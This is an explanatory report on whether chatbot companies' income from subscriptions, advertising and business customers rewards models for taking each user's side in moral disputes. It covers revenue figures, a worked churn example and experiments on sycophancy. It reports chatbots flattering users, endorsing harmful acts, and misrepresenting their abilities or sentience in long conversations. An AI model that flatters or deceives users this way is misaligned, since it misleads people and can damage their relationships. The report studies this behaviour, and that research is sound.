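# How AI companies' revenue models reward chatbots for agreeing with each user's moral views

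## How a chatbot company's income can affect its moral answers

Chatbots are programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Meta AI. People use them for work, for looking things up and for advice about their own lives, which often means asking who is in the right. The companies behind them earn money from subscribers, advertisers, business customers and people who pay for AI companions. A company's *revenue model*, the way it earns that money, may give it a reason to prefer some answers to others.

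A sister and brother, Ruth and Daniel, might quarrel over their late mother's car. Ruth looked after their mother for three years, and when their mother died, Ruth kept the car without asking anyone. Daniel thinks it belonged to both of them. They separately describe the quarrel to the same chatbot. It tells Ruth that after three years of unpaid care she had every right to the car, and it tells Daniel that Ruth had no right to take something that was half his. Each now believes that a neutral party has heard the case and sided with them.

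This is *per-user moral agreement*, in which a chatbot endorses the moral view or conduct of whichever person it is talking to, so two people on opposite sides of a quarrel are both told they are right. Ruth's and Daniel's conversations don't quite prove it, because they told different stories. Ruth probably focused on the three years and Daniel on the phone call she never made, and a careful human adviser might have given them different answers too. A better test keeps the facts the same and changes only who is speaking, so the facts can't explain a reversed verdict. The chatbot could also have given Ruth and Daniel the same answer, that Ruth had earned some recognition but should have asked about the car.

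Per-user moral agreement is one form of *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of harms and open questions by three former US consumer-protection officials, describes a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval". Sycophancy also occurs where no moral question is involved, as when a chatbot praises a bad poem. *Mirroring* is a looser term for a chatbot adapting the views and tone it expresses to those the user has shown. A chatbot that answers Ruth in her own tired, wry manner is mirroring her, even if it tells her that she should have called Daniel.

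### Other people a chatbot might please

It is easy to confuse agreement with each user with some other things a company might want.

A company may want its chatbot to offend nobody. Such a chatbot tells both Ruth and Daniel that families are complicated and that both sides have a point. This advice may be useless, but it doesn't change to suit the user. The company's motive is mainly to avoid bad headlines, complaints and trouble with regulators, rather than to keep Ruth happy.

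Or the company may want to please advertisers. A carmaker that buys ads would like the chatbot to speak well of its cars, and would probably rather not see its ad beside a bitter family argument, but it has no stake in which sibling is right. A chatbot biased toward the carmaker would nudge both siblings toward buying a second car.

The organization that pays for the chatbot can also affect its answers. Suppose an insurer has refused a claim on the car, and Ruth and Daniel each complain to the chatbot on the insurer's website. The insurer wants the refusal to stand, so a chatbot that served the insurer would tell them both they are wrong.

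A chatbot company's commercial aims can conflict within one product. Cautious advertisers favor bland answers, which are roughly the opposite of taking a user's side in a quarrel. So evidence that advertising changes a chatbot's product recommendations would not show that advertising makes it agree with users about their quarrels.

### Who pays, and for what

A subscriber pays a mostly flat price each month. Sacra's market-research profile *Anthropic* lists the company's Pro plan at $20, and OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists its low-cost Go plan at $8 in the US. Every answer uses computing power, so an extra message within the plan's limits costs the company a little and earns it nothing. The company's income depends on whether the subscriber renews. Anthropic also sells $100 and $200 plans with larger allowances and charges for use beyond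 a plan's limits, so a heavy user may move to a more expensive plan.

With advertising, the user pays little or nothing and the advertiser pays the rest. Advertisers rarely pay for the time users spend or the messages they send. OpenAI added bidding by the click in 2026, and by the end of August most campaigns in ChatGPT bid for either clicks or outcomes, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Each extra message uses computing power and earns money only on average, by creating another chance to show an ad that someone acts on. Some messages create much better chances than others. A question about which car to buy is worth more to an advertiser than an hour of conversation about Daniel's behavior. That hour may still have some value, because in some countries and under some settings, OpenAI's ad system can draw on a person's wider use of ChatGPT as well as the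 current conversation.

A *companion app* sells an ongoing relationship with an artificial character, such as a friend or romantic partner. Users generally pay by the month, and sometimes for extras, and each additional message uses computing power, as it does with any subscriber. A man who pays a chatbot for help with spreadsheets may dislike hearing that he was unfair to his sister, but he still needs the help. If he pays for a companion's affection, the same remark may spoil what he paid for.

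Business customers pay for staff seats, for the amount of text that the model reads and writes, or for both. Companies measure that text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For Sonnet 5.5, one of its cheaper models, Anthropic charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so a short exchange with 1,000 tokens in and 500 out brings in $0.007. Under metered pricing, each extra message earns money directly, which may give a company even more reason than advertising does to encourage long conversations. But the person typing is often not the person paying, and an employer has good reason to complain if its bill grows because staff enjoy long, flattering conversations.

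Hardly any large company relies on one revenue model. OpenAI lists all of these except companionship among its sources of income: advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, and metered access for developers. Business customers supply more than half of its revenue, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said advertising had an annualized run rate (recent revenue scaled up to twelve months) of $3 billion after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Mills (2026) found in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the company's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion in October. That makes advertising roughly 4 to 6% of the total, though the two numbers come from different months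 and Cyber Monday is a peak.

Anthropic has no advertising tier, according to the documents for its planned stock-market listing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). It is no longer a small company, with revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Google and Meta, by contrast, built their businesses on advertising, and their chatbots are part of those businesses. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) names both among the four firms that dominate the world's advertising market.

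| Company and chatbot | Main source of income | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Business customers, more than 50% | Consumer subscriptions, most of the rest; advertising, about 4–6% |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Metered use, 79% | Subscriptions, 21%; no advertising |
| Google (Gemini) | Advertising, across the whole company | Cloud computing, subscriptions |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Advertising, across the whole company | Little else |

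Sacra's percentages for Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026 divide income by how customers are charged, not by type of customer. A firm that buys twenty seats counts under subscriptions, and a developer who runs a consumer chat app on Claude counts under metered use. However, customers worth at least $100,000 a year supplied 74% of revenue over the twelve months to September.

The two companies' totals are also not directly comparable. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills traced an earlier $70 billion figure for OpenAI to an attempt to copy Anthropic's method for investors. Advertising would be 3 or 4% of that larger total.

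### From income to answer

How would any of this reach Ruth? Nobody at the company has to decide that the chatbot should take her side.

A user's value to a company depends on how long the user stays, which takes months or years to find out. Managers want to know sooner, so they track *engagement metrics*, measures of use such as time spent, messages sent or daily active users. They also track *retention*, the share of users who keep coming back, and *churn*, the share who leave in a given period. The revenue model should influence which of these gets the most attention. A company that relies on subscriptions should care about renewals, and one that relies on advertising should also care about daily use.

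(The word "engagement" causes some trouble here. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026), in *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, ran four experiments with 1,063 participants on how people choose among free, advertising-supported and paid plans, and they use the word for a person's immediate experience of a task. A finding about engagement in that sense says little about how many hours people spend.)

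When somebody proposes a new version of the model, the company runs an *A/B test*, which shows the old and new versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. If more people come back to the new version, the company has a good case for releasing it, but the test doesn't show why they came back. The new version might be faster and also slightly more likely to side with the user. The company then releases both changes together and may never learn which one brought people back.

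Reward signals act earlier, during training. A *reward signal* is a score that makes the model more likely to give highly rated kinds of answer. It can come from users, from paid raters, or from another model that predicts what raters would like. Ruth gives a thumbs-up to the answer that backed her, and Daniel gives one to his. Both ratings are sincere, and each on its own suggests that the chatbot served its user well. But nobody rates the two answers side by side, and Daniel doesn't get to rate what the chatbot told Ruth. A model that learns from enough ratings like these will tend to agree with each speaker, even though nobody instructed it to.

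It is hard for outsiders to know how much of this happens. The best-documented case is the ChatGPT update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it was too agreeable. Beyond that case, the most useful guide is a list of questions from Georgetown Law about things that companies have mostly not disclosed. Georgetown Law asks whether executives' pay depends on user growth or on daily messages per active user. It asks whether companies have run A/B tests of sycophantic against non-sycophantic behavior, and what those tests found about retention and conversion to paid accounts. It also asks how companies keep measures of accuracy separate from measures of user satisfaction during training. The questions cover nearly every step by which a company's income could affect a chatbot's answers, but they are not evidence that this has happened at any company.

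The link between a company's income and its chatbot's moral answers can break in several places, one of which is the company's choice of metric. When OpenAI announced its advertising tests in January 2026, it stressed that it would not optimize for time spent or revenue at the expense of users' experience, as the trade publication Search Engine Land reported. If OpenAI keeps to that, it will have one less incentive to make its chatbot agree with users. Another incentive would remain, because a user who has just heard that he was right all along may well consider that an excellent experience. OpenAI's reported measures from the advertising pilot were consumer trust, how often people dismiss ads, and how relevant the ads are. These are sensible measures for an advertising pilot, but they would not show that Ruth and Daniel had received opposite verdicts.

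Users may also not respond in the way the chain requires. Experiments suggest that people tend to like answers that take their side, but that may not lead them to renew a subscription months later. Daniel might compare his answers with Ruth's and stop trusting the chatbot. A company can also limit the score's effect on the answers by marking down flattering ones in training or holding back any version that fails a test for sycophancy. It would then have to accept whatever that does to its numbers.

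A chatbot can also learn to agree with users when no income is at stake. Raters who like hearing that they are right would push a model toward agreement even in a laboratory with no revenue. So finding that a chatbot sides with everybody does not show that its revenue model is the cause. Showing that would require a case where the incentive changed and most other things stayed the same.

### A worked example

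The numbers in this example are invented. They illustrate the incentives if agreement keeps people talking, but they are not evidence that it does.

A user's value to the company is the monthly margin (what the user brings in minus what the user costs to serve) divided by the monthly churn (the share of users who leave each month). If the margin is m and the churn is c, the company expects m in the first month, m(1 − c) in the second because some users have left, m(1 − c)² in the third, and so on, which adds up to m/c. At 5% churn, the average user stays 20 months. The formula ignores interest and the cost of winning the user, and it assumes that churn never changes.

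For example, a subscriber might pay $20 a month and send 300 messages, each of which costs the company $0.01. That leaves a margin of $17 a month, or $340 over the average subscription if 5% of subscribers cancel each month. An advertising-funded user who sends as many messages at the same cost, and is equally likely to leave, might bring in $0.015 a message. The company then makes $1.50 a month from that user, or $30 in total.

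Now suppose the chatbot becomes more agreeable and people send 330 messages instead of 300.

| | Subscriber | Advertising-funded user |
|---|---|---|
| 300 messages, 5% churn | $340 | $30 |
| 330 messages, 5% churn | $334 | $33 |
| 330 messages, 4.5% churn | about $371 | about $36.70 |

If users leave at the same rate as before, the extra conversation costs the company $6 on the subscriber and earns it $3 on the ad-supported user. Advertising rewards the company both for keeping users and for getting them to talk more. A flat subscription rewards it only for keeping them, and more conversation adds expense, so the most profitable subscriber keeps paying but rarely uses the chatbot.

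Subscriptions can also reward a chatbot for agreeing with users, if agreement makes them less likely to cancel. If churn falls from 5% to 4.5%, the subscriber's value rises by $31 and the advertising-funded user's by less than $7. Churn has to fall only to about 4.91% for the subscriber to be worth more than at the start, even after the cost of the extra messages. An A/B test with a million subscribers in each group could detect a change that small, and a company that found one would have a good commercial reason to keep the agreeable version.

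The company's total gain depends on how many users of each kind it has. With more than about five advertising-funded users for every subscriber, the small gains from the advertising-funded users add up to more than the large gains from subscribers. ChatGPT's ratio of free users to subscribers has been far higher than that. Rosendo-Rios and Shukla cite a 2025 estimate that over 98% of its users paid nothing. In their experiments, adding a single advertising-supported plan led free users to upgrade but tempted paying subscribers to downgrade, and offering two such plans reduced the temptation to downgrade. In the example, the company loses $310 when a subscriber downgrades, so introducing advertising gives it, if anything, more reason than before to keep its subscribers content.

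The example assumes that each advertising-funded user brings in $4.50 a month, which is high by today's standards. ChatGPT's annual advertising run rate of $3 billion, spread over more than a billion weekly users, comes to about 25 cents a month each. That average is too low for the people who see ads, since it includes subscribers on ad-free plans and users in countries without ads, but the gap is wide. Lower revenue could reverse the incentive, because if a message earns less in advertising than it costs to answer, every extra message loses money, and so does every extra month the user stays.

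A company in that position would want more conversation only because it expected advertising to earn more later. According to Axios, OpenAI has told investors to expect $100 billion in advertising revenue in 2030, assuming 2.75 billion weekly users. That is about $3 per user per month.

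## Do people reward chatbots that take their side?

The worked example assumed that a more agreeable chatbot gets people to talk more or cancel less. If that is false, agreeing with users earns a company nothing, regardless of who pays for the chatbot. The assumption isn't obviously true, because people drift away from friends who agree with everything, and some pay for editors and therapists who will disagree with them.

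Three experiments from 2026 bear most directly on the assumption. In two, people preferred the chatbot that took their side, while in the third they slightly preferred the one that took their side less. The results conflict less than they seem to, mostly because the researchers compared different kinds of chatbot.

### How often chatbots endorse the person asking

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how agreeable chatbots already are. They tested 11 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other developers, giving each one 3,027 requests for personal advice that a person had already answered. Most of the human answers were top-voted Reddit replies, and a few came from professional advice columnists. The human advisers endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do in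 39% of cases, while the models did so in about 87%.

Cheng and colleagues write that the models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", but the difference is in percentage points, as the counts for each model show in the preprint of the same paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). A 49% relative increase would raise the human rate of 39% to only 58%. For the advice requests, the difference is 48 points, compared with the abstract's 49, so the models endorsed the asker more than twice as often as people did.

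These percentages leave out most of the answers. The researchers kept only those that GPT-4o classified as plainly endorsing the asker's conduct or plainly not endorsing it, because human checkers often disagreed about the rest. That removed between 57% and 86% of each model's answers and 68% of the human ones. When all answers are counted, GPT-5 openly endorsed the asker 39% of the time, Claude 18% and the human advisers 12%. Two of the smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, were about level with the humans. So most of these models are more approving than popular Reddit commenters, but a typical answer to a request for advice takes no clear side.

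The researchers also used a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They picked 2,000 posts in which the top-voted verdict went against the writer, and the models cleared the writer in 51% of them. One writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of trash on a tree branch. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable. The human figure for these posts is zero only because of how the researchers selected them, and some readers of each post probably took the writer's side. The researchers also tested 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the answers that took a side.

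None of this evidence quite shows that people reward chatbots for agreeing with each user's moral views, because the other party to the dispute never consults the chatbot. A chatbot that excused everybody would score just as high as one that adapted to each user's views.

### What people thought of the agreeable answers

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the narrator of one of four Reddit quarrels. Reddit readers had judged the narrator wrong in all four, and GPT-4o had disagreed. One narrator, for example, announced a pregnancy at a family Christmas three weeks after the host's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read an AI reply that backed either the narrator or the Reddit verdict. In the third experiment, 800 people chatted live with a chatbot for eight rounds about a quarrel from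 their own lives. The chatbot took either their side or the other side.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the agreeable version. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, reply labeled as human or AI (801) | Own quarrel, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
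| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own quarrels, which is the case that matters. Even then, one conversation raised people's belief that they were in the right by 25% and cut their willingness to make amends by 10%. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and half of those who had received agreeable answers apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

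A company would care most about the effect on people's willingness to ask again. The average rating for this rose 13% in both the live chat and the first of the imagined quarrels. Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy "drives engagement", but they didn't check whether anyone came back.

People liked a reply better and were more inclined to return when it was labeled as written by a human rather than an AI. But an agreeable reply swayed people about equally under either label, so a notice saying "this is an AI" would probably not protect anyone.

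Users might punish flattery if they could recognize it. In a news article about the research, Stanford (2026) reported that participants found the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots equally objective, and suggested that users couldn't tell when an AI was overly agreeable. The evidence for this in the preprint is thin because few participants mentioned fairness or objectivity. When they wrote freely about their conversations, 7% of those who had the agreeable chatbot and 8% of those who had the disagreeable one said it was fair or objective.

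People notice a chatbot's agreement when researchers ask about it directly. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than restrained ones by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large difference. (A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread.) The gap in perceived "uncritical agreement" was wider when the conversation was about a moral issue than when it was about another personal matter. But people can notice agreement without objecting to it. Ruth can see that the chatbot agrees with her about the car, but she may think it agrees because she is right.

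### The chatbot on the other side of the comparison

The live-chat results depend heavily on how the disagreeable chatbot was instructed. Cheng and colleagues told the agreeable chatbot to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the disagreeable one to regard them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both had to stay polite and empathic, but the second was set to disapprove before the user had typed anything.

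Few companies would sell a chatbot that was told to condemn its users. The agreeable chatbot was close to what companies already sold, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often when given the same conversations. The experiment therefore roughly compares an ordinary 2025 chatbot with one told to condemn. People preferred the ordinary one by a fairly modest margin, considering the alternative, and many of them may have done so because they disliked being condemned rather than because they liked being flattered.

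Cheng and colleagues did not test an adviser in between, one that might tell Ruth she had earned some recognition but should have called her brother. They acknowledge the gap and explain that people often took "neutral" answers as quiet approval, which makes a neutral version hard to build. Still, a company that wanted to make its chatbot less sycophantic would most likely consider this version, and the results don't show how many users it would lose by adopting it.

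### An experiment with an ordinary chatbot and a more agreeable one

The economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the opposite change in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* by making an ordinary chatbot more agreeable. They also had people make decisions without a chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues had not done.

The researchers recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each of them ten decisions from a list of 30. Some had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others were matters of taste or conscience. In one, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers doubled whatever was sent, but there was a 10% chance that it would be lost. Before deciding, participants said which way they were leaning, for instance toward sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They were then randomly assigned to decide immediately, talk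 to the ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talk to one with an added instruction to help them feel confident about the way they were leaning.

On average, 62% of the arguments the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, and the extra instruction increased this to 77%. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the ordinary chatbot pairs of standard opening messages that described the same task but gave opposite leanings. It was 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for one option when the message leaned toward that option than when it leaned toward the other. This comes closer than the Reddit posts to testing whether a chatbot agrees with each user, although most of the tasks have nothing to do with morals.

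Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, although 82% of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected slanted advice to push people further apart. Without a chatbot, the two sides ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart in their final choices. A conversation with the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, with both sides moving toward the middle by similar amounts. With the more agreeable chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot.

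Conlon and Schwardmann think the explanation is that even a slanted adviser mentions some facts and objections the user hadn't considered, and that people can discount the slant if they expect it. In support of this, participants who talked to the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer. Choices also converged more when the chatbot stated more facts, and among people who used AI at least weekly. These last two findings are only correlations, and frequent users may differ from other people in many ways. But if experienced users do learn to discount agreement, they may also come to find it less appealing, and a company would then gain less from an agreeable chatbot later in a subscription than at the start.

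After each chat, participants rated how useful and how enjoyable it was, from 1 to 5. They also chose between the same chatbot and a different one for a later conversation. One of these choices took effect for 1% of participants, so choosing had only slightly more consequence than answering a survey question.

| Effect on | More agreeable instead of ordinary | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
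| Usefulness (average 3.52) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (average 3.51) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Share wanting the same chatbot again (average 65%) | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

People liked the extra agreement slightly less. The differences are tiny, and the drop in the share who wanted the same chatbot again could be chance, since it is significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. But the experiment is large enough to rule out much of a gain, because the plausible range for that share runs from a loss of about three points to roughly no change. Replacing an older model with a better one had a much larger, positive effect on how much people liked the chatbot, even though they didn't know which model they had. A company that looked only at this table would invest in a better model and leave the level of agreement unchanged.

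### Moral choices and personal quarrels

Eight of the 30 tasks involved moral or social concerns, including the gift to a stranger, redistributing a prize between a winner and a loser, contributing to a common fund, and naming a price for a carbon offset. The ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together on these tasks about as much as on the others. (The offset question had a wording error that seems to have reversed some people's answers, but Conlon and Schwardmann report that it doesn't affect their conclusions.) Participants were a little less keen to consult AI about moral tasks than about the rest.

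This is reassuring about moral decisions in general, but it is weaker evidence about Ruth and Daniel. Someone deciding how much of $3 to give away has done nothing yet and has no family relationship at stake. Ruth has already taken the car, so a chatbot that criticizes her is criticizing something she did to her brother, which she can defend by pointing to her three years of unpaid care. People probably want agreement more when their own conduct is at issue. The estimates of which chatbot people preferred also pool all 30 tasks, so results from tasks such as tax bills and stock forecasts could hide a preference for agreement on the moral ones.

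A chatbot also has less to add to a quarrel than to a discussion of taxes, because it has information about how taxes work but only Ruth's account of Daniel. It could help most by asking her how the matter looks to him. Cheng and colleagues' agreeable chatbot raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the disagreeable one. If people benefit from slanted advice because it still includes some facts and objections, they will benefit least when the chatbot has only one side of a quarrel.

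Conlon and Schwardmann accept that agreement may do more damage in matters closer to people's identity, such as conflicts between people. They also point out that Cheng and colleagues' experiments can't show whether AI advice leaves people worse off than no advice, because every participant received AI advice.

### A preferred level of agreement

The experiments may be compatible if users have a preferred level of agreement, which economists call a *bliss point*. A chatbot that agrees less than this seems cold or hostile, and one that agrees more becomes tiresome or useless. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the bliss point. People would then dislike a chatbot that condemns them, as Cheng and colleagues found, and also have no use for one that agrees even more than usual.

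An experiment by the psychologists Braden Hall and William Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, supports this. Lee (2026) describes the results in a Korean article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose AI that agrees"). Each of 438 people picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots: one that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions.

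People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again than those who talked to the challenging one. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and worked through their thoughts in more detail. The ordinary chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one.

So in personal matters too, adding validation to an ordinary chatbot seems to gain little, and replacing it with a critic makes people like it less. But if the three groups were equal in size, each had 146 people, and a study of that size would usually miss a difference of less than about a third of a standard deviation. The effects Conlon and Schwardmann found were much smaller than that.

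The business case for flattery also depends on what a company measures. Users wrote longer replies to the challenging chatbot, so a company that counted words typed would rate it highly, even though a survey of users would favor the flattering one.

If there is a peak, where it lies matters a great deal to a company. Suppose that liking falls with the square of the distance from the preferred level:

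liking = L − k(a − a*)²

Here a is the share of the chatbot's arguments that support the user, a* is the share that users like best, L is how much they like the chatbot at a*, and k sets how fast liking falls on either side. Raising the share from 62% to 77% lowered the chatbot's usefulness rating by 0.07 points. If the peak were at 62%, lowering the share to 50% would reduce the rating by only about 0.04 points on the five-point scale, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak. A company could then offer balanced advice with almost no loss in ratings.

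This calculation assumes a curve that nobody has measured. Conlon and Schwardmann never tested a chatbot less slanted than the ordinary one, so their results would look the same if users' favorite level were well below 62%. In that case, companies would be supplying more agreement than their customers want. The curve might also be steep for personal quarrels and flat for tax bills. The three experiments cover condemnation, challenge, ordinary agreement and extra agreement, but not mild, even-handed disagreement.

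The level of sycophancy people prefer probably also depends on what they want from the conversation. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gave novices problem-solving tasks with chatbots of high and low sycophancy. The novices rated the less sycophantic one higher for offering alternative ideas, improving their work and keeping them engaged in the task. But when it contradicted one participant's mistaken theory about a machine-learning problem, the participant kept the theory and marked the chatbot down as unreliable, which suggests that people may penalize a chatbot for being right even when the answer can be checked.

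A customer who uses a chatbot for coding will eventually find out whether its advice worked, so bad advice may lose the company that customer. Ruth can't run a program to find out that she was wrong about the car in the quarrel with her brother. She may never learn that the chatbot's advice was flattery, especially if it persuades her to stop speaking to him.

### Stated intentions and actual use

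None of these experiments charged people for a chatbot or tracked which one they used the next day. Conlon and Schwardmann came closest to measuring real use by having participants choose a chatbot for a later task, a choice that had a small chance of counting. OpenAI's A/B test before the April 2025 update did measure users' behavior, as have some retention experiments on companion apps. But there seems to be no public experiment that varies how much an ordinary chatbot agrees with users when giving moral advice and then measures how many renew their subscriptions.

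Real chat logs can show how people respond to chatbots, though not why. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses logs from heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. The researchers labeled individual messages and measured how much longer each conversation continued, adjusting for how far along it already was. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. They also tended to continue longer after a chatbot misrepresented its abilities or sentience, or told users that they or their ideas had grand significance.

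That looks like a reward for flattery under a revenue model that profits from long conversations, but people who have fallen in love with a chatbot have their own reasons to keep talking to it, and may well have prompted the romantic messages. The logs also come from people in serious trouble, so they are a poor guide to how a typical subscriber responds to advice about a sibling. Nor does a long conversation show that the user will renew their subscription months later.

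A ratings experiment also can't settle whether agreement is profitable, because the commercially important effects may be very small. In the worked example, keeping one more subscriber in a thousand each month was enough to make agreement profitable. No experiment with 438 or even 2,405 people could detect that difference.

### Whether differently funded companies ship different models

If advertising gave companies an especially strong reason to make chatbots agreeable, models from Google and Meta might agree with users more than Anthropic's do. Cheng and colleagues' preprint gives counts for each model that can be used to check this. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, before ChatGPT carried any advertising.

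| Model and company | Company funded mainly by advertising? | Endorsed people asking for advice | Endorsed harmful acts | Endorsed harmful acts, counting all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | No | 91% | 67% | 15% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | No | 91% | 57% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic) | No | 79% | 29% | 8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | Yes | 80% | 25% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | Yes | 94% | 70% | 13% |
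| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Yes | 91% | 57% | 12% |

The first two columns of percentages count only answers that took a clear side. The last one includes the rest.

The models' ranking doesn't follow their companies' revenue models. Google's model ranks next to Anthropic's, and Meta's models rank next to OpenAI's. The ranking also depends on how one treats evasive answers. When the models took a side, GPT-5 endorsed harmful acts about twice as often as Claude, but it took a side in only 8% of its answers. Across all answers, it endorsed them about half as often as Claude.

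The models differ in more than their companies' income. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an older and lighter model than GPT-5. Meta released its Llama models for anyone to download and run, so their answers needn't appear alongside advertisements, and Meta may tune its own Meta AI app differently. The researchers tested a version of GPT-4o from before the April 2025 update, and they used OpenAI's developer service rather than the ChatGPT app, where the company can add its own instructions. An OpenAI model also sorted the answers, and it might classify those in its own style differently from others.

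Models from a single company can differ as much as models from rivals. Of two models from the French developer Mistral, the smaller endorsed 77% of the people asking for advice and the larger endorsed 90%. For harmful acts, the rates were 24% and 40%. Differences this large within one company mean that comparing four companies can't show much about the effect of advertising.

In a wider and more recent survey, Conlon and Schwardmann sent their 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less slanted than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as slanted as the deliberately agreeable one. The slant has shown no upward trend since 2024. The estimated change is a fall of a quarter of a percentage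 point a year, which is indistinguishable from zero.

If more agreement reliably won customers, one might expect some of those 17 companies to have noticed by now and made their models more agreeable. They haven't, which fits the idea of a preferred level of agreement. This is weaker evidence about moral advice, because the messages concerned the 30 set tasks and none described a quarrel. The models also answered through developer services under the researchers' instructions, so the trend would not show whether a company had made only its consumer app more agreeable. The trend also pools all the companies, which could hide a rise at one of them.

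The slant appears at all of these companies, however they make money. This suggests a shared cause, and training on human ratings is an obvious candidate. Advertising or subscriptions might change the size of the slant, but they don't seem necessary to produce it.

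## What economic models predict for advertising and subscriptions

When experiments are too small to show whether agreeing with users earns a company more money, economists can use models. They specify what users want and how the company makes money, then work out which answers would earn it the most. Their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions, especially about what the company can choose.

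Most economic models of chatbots let the company choose how many ads to show, how good the answers are or what to charge, but not whether the chatbot sides with the user. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) is an exception. (Xiaoyu Cheng is not the Cheng who led the *Science* experiments.) Older economic research on news is also directly relevant, because a newspaper chooses how far to slant its stories toward what readers already think.

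### Newspapers that slant toward their readers

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed but dislike blatant slant. In their model, a newspaper receives data and slants its report by leaving facts out rather than inventing them. If unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one newspaper can write about fears of recession and another about a coming recovery, without either printing anything false. A newspaper earns money only from sales, and people buy it if they expect to enjoy it enough to justify the price.

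A paper can charge more when readers like it more, so it supplies the slant they like best, which puts the story somewhere between the data and their belief. In symbols, the data is d, the reader's belief is b, the slant is s and the printed story is n = d + s. The reader's enjoyment is

u − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

where u is the basic value of the news, χ is the dislike of slant, φ is the taste for confirmation and P is the price. The slant that maximizes enjoyment is

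s = φ/(χ + φ) × (b − d)

A reader's preferred slant depends on how much they value accuracy relative to having their beliefs confirmed. If they value both equally, the newspaper's story falls halfway between the data and their belief. If they don't value confirmation at all, the newspaper reports the data without slant. Readers' enjoyment falls with the square of the story's distance from their preferred slant, as in the earlier calculation about users' preferred level of agreement.

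Competition doesn't remove the slant. When all readers share a belief, two rival newspapers print the same slanted story as a monopolist would, but at a lower price. When readers' beliefs are spread evenly over a range that isn't too wide, a single newspaper slants its stories toward the middle. Two rivals move apart so that they don't have to undercut each other's prices, and each slants toward a position 1.5 times as far from the center as the most extreme readers' beliefs.

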